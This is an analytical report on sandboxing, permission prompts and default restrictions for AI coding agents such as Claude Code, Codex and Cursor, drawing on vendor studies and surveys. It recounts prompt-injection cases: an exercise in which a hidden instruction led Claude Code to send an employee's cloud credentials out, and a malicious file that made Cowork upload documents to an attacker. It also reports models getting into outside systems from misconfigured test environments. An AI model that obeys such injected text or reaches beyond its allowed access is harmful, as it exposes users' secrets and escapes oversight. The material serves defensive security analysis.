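`npm install` downloads packages for a JavaScript project and may run scripts that come with them. Codex blocks the command from reaching the network and asks the developer for approval. Claude Code, in its asking mode, also asks. If the developer approves in Claude Code, an installation script can read their cloud keys, change the shell startup file and connect to any server. Shai-Hulud, the credential-stealing malware that spreads through hijacked packages, needs little more than that access. A developer who approves the command in Codex also relies on their own judgement, but the test suite,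 the build and dozens of other commands that never need the network stay inside Codex's boundary.

With the sandbox on, Claude Code is in some ways the more finely adjustable of the two. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no direct connection and can reach the network only through a proxy. The list of permitted sites starts empty, and Claude Code normally prompts the user the first time a command tries to reach a new site. Users can hide individual credentials or replace them with placeholders, which the proxy swaps for the real values in requests to approved sites.

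The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file-editing tools follow the permission rules, and local helper programs that connect Claude to outside services run with the user's full access.

The sandbox also does not always start. If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default AppArmor policy stops bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs, so the administrator has to add an exception. A setting makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable, but it is also off by default. Continuing without the sandbox is the reverse of fail-safe defaults, under which a fault should lead to a refusal that somebody notices.

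An organisation can use managed settings to turn on the sandbox for its developers, require it to start and forbid retries outside it. The sandbox, which is otherwise opt-in, is then enforced for the commands Claude runs.

Compatibility may explain why Anthropic leaves its sandbox off by default. According to its documentation, most database drivers and plain `ssh` cannot connect from inside the sandbox, even to a permitted host. A developer whose tools stop working on the first day might blame the agent. Cursor and OpenAI face the same difficulty but turn their sandboxes on by default.

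Even a sandbox that is on by default does not protect every user. Cursor's sandbox requires Linux kernel 6.2 or later, and on Windows it requires WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. Zed's sandbox does not support ordinary Windows shells. Docker's filter was also available on only some Linux distributions when it first became the default.

### An agent inside a container

Many developers run an agent in a Docker container, either instead of the agent's own sandbox or in addition to it. Docker's default seccomp profile then keeps a hijacked agent away from riskier parts of the host's kernel, such as io_uring and user namespaces. Separately, the container's mount namespace hides any part of the host's disk that hasn't been mounted into the container.

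The filter cannot restrict where the agent connects, because it cannot read the memory that holds the destination's address. It therefore treats a connection to a company's own code server the same as one to an attacker's. Docker's defaults let a container make outbound connections, so the agent can send out anything it can read.

The filter cannot protect particular files either. If the developer mounts a folder of cloud keys so that the agent can deploy the project, or passes a token in an environment variable, the filter does not restrict who can read them. The agent also needs the project folder, usually with write access, and a credential for the model. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials. It advises using this setup only with trusted code.

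Codex's Linux sandbox is awkward to run inside a default Docker container because Bubblewrap has to create namespaces, which Docker's filter blocks. OpenAI acknowledges that the sandbox may not work in a container that blocks these operations. In that case, it advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`, which turns off Codex's own sandbox.

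A developer who follows the second half of this advice but not the first gets a stronger barrier around the kernel but an open network, whereas Codex running directly on the machine would have had no network access. OpenAI's example container avoids this with a firewall that permits only listed destinations, and it grants the permissions bubblewrap needs, so both layers can run. But a developer has to choose that example, and a plain `docker run` includes no such firewall.

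### MicroVMs and what they cost the user

A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own small Linux kernel. To escape, a hijacked agent would have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine, which offers far less to attack than the full kernel an agent in a container would face. Amazon uses microVMs to separate customers' programs in its Lambda service.

This kernel boundary does not solve the problems of file and network access. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs, automatically mounts the current folder, and Prasakis lists as an accepted risk that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in it. SideKernel keeps Claude's credentials outside the virtual machine and adds them to outgoing requests. With one command, the user can block all internet access except the connection to the model, but cannot yet permit a chosen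 list of sites.

Sandboxing an agent makes ordinary work harder. Prasakis surveyed people who had used any type of sandbox with a coding agent. Of 33 respondents, eight had trouble with networking, such as opening a web page served from inside the sandbox. Eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found sharing files difficult or slow. He recruited respondents mainly through his own contacts and calls the results anecdotal.

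Prasakis then checked five microVM products for 23 features related to these complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a commercial product, each had 19, and the other three had 12. He could not get a sixth product to run on either of two Macs. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the test, so its tie for first place should be treated with some caution. The low scores of the other three are more informative. In those products, for example, a developer must decide which network ports to open before the sandbox starts, often without knowing which ones the project will use.

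SideKernel reduces this friction partly by giving up some strictness. It automatically forwards to the host any port the agent opens, so a malicious agent could present a service of its own on the developer's machine. Docker also gave up some strictness in its filter to reduce friction.

A vendor can take on some of the work of isolation by building a virtual machine into the product. According to Willison, Anthropic runs its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in a full virtual machine and uses gVisor for the Claude.ai website. Cowork users therefore get a separate kernel by default, while Anthropic's Claude Code runs shell commands on users' own machines with no sandbox by default.

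## Whether users keep agent defaults, and what carries over from containers

For most of its existence, Claude Code asked for permission before running almost any command. Anthropic can see how many sessions still work that way, and it has published figures that come close to measuring how often users keep this default. But nearly all the numbers on agents come from vendors, and outsiders cannot check them.

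### Sessions that run without approval

New users of Claude Code let about 20% of their sessions run with every action approved automatically, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users do this about twice as often, which would be around 40% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so many seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble.

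*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, sampled all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, which avoids the usual bias from relying on volunteers. But only people who like the product stay long enough to become experienced, so part of the rise could come from cautious users giving up. Anthropic adds that part of the rise may come from people adjusting a product that made them approve each action.

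By August 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Fewer than 75% therefore began in the default asking mode, since Claude Code has other modes that also ask less. These figures count sessions, so frequent users weigh more than occasional ones. Even so, the share of sessions in the default mode is below the 80% to 94% of tenants that kept Microsoft's sign-in package, which interrupts people far less.

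OpenAI has published less. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that strict approvals drive some Codex users to Full Access, a mode without a sandbox or prompts, but they do not say what share of users switch. They also report that most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI is in Auto-review mode, where a second agent decides whether a command may run outside the sandbox, though OpenAI's staff are hardly typical users.

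Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that a third of Cursor requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. This figure doesn't measure how many users kept the default, because some of the other requests never had the sandbox available. Cursor introduced it gradually, and *Agent Sandboxing*, a Cursor forum announcement, says that models without sandbox support fell back on a list of permitted commands.

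### How many prompts a sandbox saves

Users should be more likely to keep a sandbox on if it interrupts them less, and all three vendors claim that their sandboxes greatly reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% fall in prompts among the company's own staff, who used a sandbox that other users have to turn on. Haugland reports a smaller reduction for Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Nobody assigned Cursor's users to one group or the other, so the difference may partly reflect who had the sandbox and what they were working on.

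Trębacz and colleagues claim that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often with Auto-review. Of the 10,000 actions in their illustration, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need permission to leave it. The reviewing agent approves 713 of those and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asks the user about the other three, so the user gets three prompts instead of the 720 they would have faced without the reviewer.

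The three vendors' figures can't be ranked because each vendor compared its product with a different starting point. They also count interruptions, which a product could eliminate by approving everything, so a lower count doesn't show that a product is safer. The figures support the claim that sandboxes make agents less tiresome to use, but none of the vendors has publicly reported whether people then keep the sandbox.

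### Permission rules in public repositories

A user tired of approving a command can save a rule that lets it run without a prompt. Claude Code stores these rules in a settings file. Developers normally keep their personal copy out of shared code, but UpGuard (2026), a security company, found 18,470 personal copies that people had published on GitHub.

| What the file lets Claude Code do unasked | Share of files |
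|---|---|
| Delete files with `rm` | 22.2% |
| Fetch or send data with `curl` | 21.3% |
| Push code to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program through Node | 14.4% |
| Start a shell, and so run any command | 2.6% |

An agent allowed to run any Python program can do almost anything, because the program can itself delete files and open network connections. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding something. The lack of such rules matters less in the asking mode, where anything without a rule still produces a prompt.

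UpGuard also warned about `find`, a search tool that 29% of the files allowed, because it can run other programs. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) at first treated `find` as a risk for the same reason. They withdrew 62 findings after learning from the product's documentation that a general approval of `find` does not cover the options that run programs or delete files. If this exception already applied in January, UpGuard's warning overstates the danger.

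Kapner and colleagues found far fewer broad permissions in projects' shared configurations. Of 2,660 public setups, 67 (2.5%) let the agent run any shell command or gave it wide use of a program that can run other programs. Among the 533 setups that had settings or hook files, the share was 12.6%, which is the fairer comparison. Their search favoured repositories that advertise their agent tools, and the researchers do not generalise from it.

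Anthropic's count is much higher. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell command. Five per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, so nearly everyone who had written such a rule had written a very broad one. Anthropic counted users, who may each have many projects, whereas the GitHub studies counted files and repositories. Its count is also the only one of the three that doesn't depend on what people chose to publish.

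In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) searched 10,008 public repositories for agent configuration files that set limits. Fewer than 1% of 6,145 files did, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's automated jobs. Madatha calls this result only indicative, because the program that read the files was fragile and the result rests on 31 correct matches. Many of the files are also plain-language instructions to the model, which would not normally contain permission settings.

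Saved approvals can also leak secrets, because a rule may store the approved command word for word, including any password in it. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The scan found 428 personal settings files that developers had published by accident, 33 of which contained credentials.

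### Whether closed defaults drift open

Wang and colleagues argue that strict default permissions loosen with use, because each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do and almost nothing narrows it again. In April 2026 they found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, with any means of reducing permissions. They worked from public documentation and did no user studies, so they described how permissions could widen over time but did not measure it.

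Claude Code's design allows restrictions to loosen over time. According to Anthropic, "don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but is permanent within the project for shell commands. A developer who allows the test command on Monday and Python on Thursday will still have both permissions in that project a year later.

The closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's statement that the share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. That fits the drift argument well, but Anthropic did not say whether it followed the same people over time. New users who wrote broad rules on their first day would produce the same growth. Vendors already have the data for a proper test, which would track everyone who joined in a given month and record what their agents could do without asking after one month, six months and a year.

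Product design can slow drift. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes how the open-source agent OpenCode handles "always allow". OpenCode looks up the command in a table of about 130 entries and saves a narrow rule, so approving one `git commit` covers later commits but not every use of Git.

Vendors can also reverse this widening of permissions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and any saved rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs stops applying. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again if the user leaves auto mode. Wang and colleagues' claim that permissions only widen was roughly right in April but is less accurate now.

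### People who move the boundary

Many people turn off an agent's default restrictions because they already run it inside a container or sandbox, so changing the default does not always leave them unprotected. Docker markets its sandboxes as a place to run agents without approvals, and Anthropic supplies an example container so that Claude Code can work unattended.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes its settings for Claude Code. They approved every shell command and file edit in advance, but they also turned on the sandbox, blocked web access and barred the agent from reading SSH and cloud keys. A survey that counted approval prompts would record this setup as abandoning the default, yet it was stricter than the default in some respects, since Claude Code ships with the sandbox off.

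So Anthropic's 25% probably includes some sessions inside a container or virtual machine, and nobody outside the company can say how many.

### The case for strict defaults and the case for moderate ones

Trębacz and colleagues make the best-documented case for moderation. They say frequent prompts push users to switch off all limits, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they do not understand. Inside OpenAI, they found a "sizable minority" who allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file gave permanent permission to start a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

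The case for strict defaults rests on attacks that no reviewer would notice. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had little basis for blocking this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking network access or hiding the credentials file would have stopped it every time. Anthropic has since designed its classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, but the classifier can still fail to recognise a secret.

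Invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a strict profile blocks 90% of harmful actions but only half of users keep it, while a moderate one blocks 60% and 95% keep it. The earlier product *r* × *b* gives

- strict: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45;
- moderate: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

The moderate profile stops more harm overall. At 50% retention, the strict profile would stop less harm even if it blocked everything, because 0.50 is less than 0.57. To match the moderate profile, it needs about 63% retention (0.57 / 0.90). The next table gives the break-even from the other side.

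| Retention of the strict profile | Harm it stops | What a moderate profile must block to match it, at 95% retention |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 38% |
| 50% | 45% | 47% |
| 63% | 57% | 60% |
| 80% | 72% | 76% |

This assumes that people who leave have no protection. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that something else, such as their own container, stops for them. The share stopped under each profile is then *r* × *b* + (1 − *r*) × *c*. With the original numbers, the two profiles stop equal shares when *c* is about 27%, and the strict profile stops more when *c* is higher. If most of those who leave are careful people with virtual machines, they lose little protection by leaving the strict profile.

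The users who abandon a strict profile may equally be the people most at risk. For example, if 50 of 100 users run agents lightly and meet one harmful action each, and the other 50 run them heavily and meet two each, there are 150 harmful actions in all. If all the heavy users abandon the strict profile, it stops 45 of the 50 actions that light users meet, or 30% of the total. If only five heavy users abandon the moderate profile, it stops 84 of the 140 actions that the remaining users meet, or 56% of the total. The figures on experienced users of Claude Code make this pattern fairly plausible.

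A profile can be strict by asking for approval more often or by permitting less, a distinction the discussion above doesn't make. Anthropic's tests suggest that asking achieves very little. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

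If the asking mode has a retention of at most 75% and blocks 13.6% of dangerous commands, it stops at most about 10% of them overall. Auto mode would match that with a retention of only 12%. The true gap is probably smaller. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The company that ran the comparison also built the classifier and was explaining why it had made the classifier the default. Still, it would take a lot of bias to eliminate a gap of that size.

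Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

A sandbox, unlike a prompt, stays as effective when the user gets tired. OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion. Its *Running Codex safely* includes a company configuration that allows only the two sandboxed modes, so staff cannot choose Full Access, and sends requests to cross the boundary to the automatic reviewer. For those staff, the sandbox is enforced and its retention is close to 1, while the approvals are moderate.

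Nobody has shown that strict defaults cause users to abandon them. Experienced users may turn prompts off because the prompts annoy them or because they have come to trust the model. If the reason is trust, they would not keep a gentler default either. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning new users one of two defaults and comparing the groups six months later.

### Where the comparison with containers holds

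Docker's filter is good evidence that a shared default can work, but an agent differs from a web server in ways that affect both *r* and *b*.

An ordinary service makes much the same system calls every day, but an agent's commands change with each task, and Haugland says that even basic test and build steps often need unexpected privileges. In OpenAI's illustration, 7.2% of actions needed to leave the sandbox. If they were spread at random, a task of 20 actions would meet the boundary at least once with a probability of

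1 − (1 − 0.072)²⁰ ≈ 78%.

Real requests come in clusters, so the true figure is probably lower. But when a container conflicts with Docker's filter, it does so once and somebody fixes it, whereas an agent keeps running into its limits, and each time the user has another reason to turn them off.

An agent can also request permission to run commands outside its sandbox. When Docker's filter blocks a system call from nginx, nginx gets an error and has no way to request an exception. Cursor's developers had to teach their agent to request wider permissions, because at first it kept repeating the command that had failed. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, whereas a container's operator makes this kind of decision once, before the program starts. A tired user or a persuasive injected prompt can lead Claude Code's process to let a command run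 outside the sandbox.

The two kinds of default also protect different things. Docker's filter guards the host's kernel, while an agent on a laptop can do its worst damage with ordinary file reads and network connections. Limiting which servers the agent can reach can also fail to prevent this damage. Claude Cowork's virtual machine allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents there, into an attacker's account, even with the sandbox working as designed. A profile copied from Docker would have a low *b* against this kind of theft.

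Users can turn off all the restrictions with one option, `--privileged` in Docker and a bypass mode in most agents. Agent users have more reason to do so, because bypass mode saves them time in every session. A privileged container runs no better than an ordinary one unless the program needs the extra powers, so most Docker users have no reason to try it.

A boundary also works only if someone configures it correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems from misconfigured test environments.

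Agents have one advantage over containers: their vendors can quickly change the default for people who have never touched it. Docker's update against Copy Fail reached a host only when its owner installed it. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, and a week later the change began to apply to new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Large companies and users of the paid API got more time to review the change, and anyone who had set their own mode kept it. Anthropic had also removed one way to override the default. Kapner and colleagues note that since version 2.1.257, a project's settings file can no longer put Claude Code into bypass mode.

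Docker's developers learned about broken programs from complaints, whereas an agent's vendor can count how often each limit blocks something and how many users then switch it off. The vendor could loosen the few rules that users tend to switch off and keep the rest. But a vendor can also loosen a default for millions of people in a week, and so far vendors have published only the numbers that support the changes they made. Anthropic, for example, has not yet said how many users kept auto mode.
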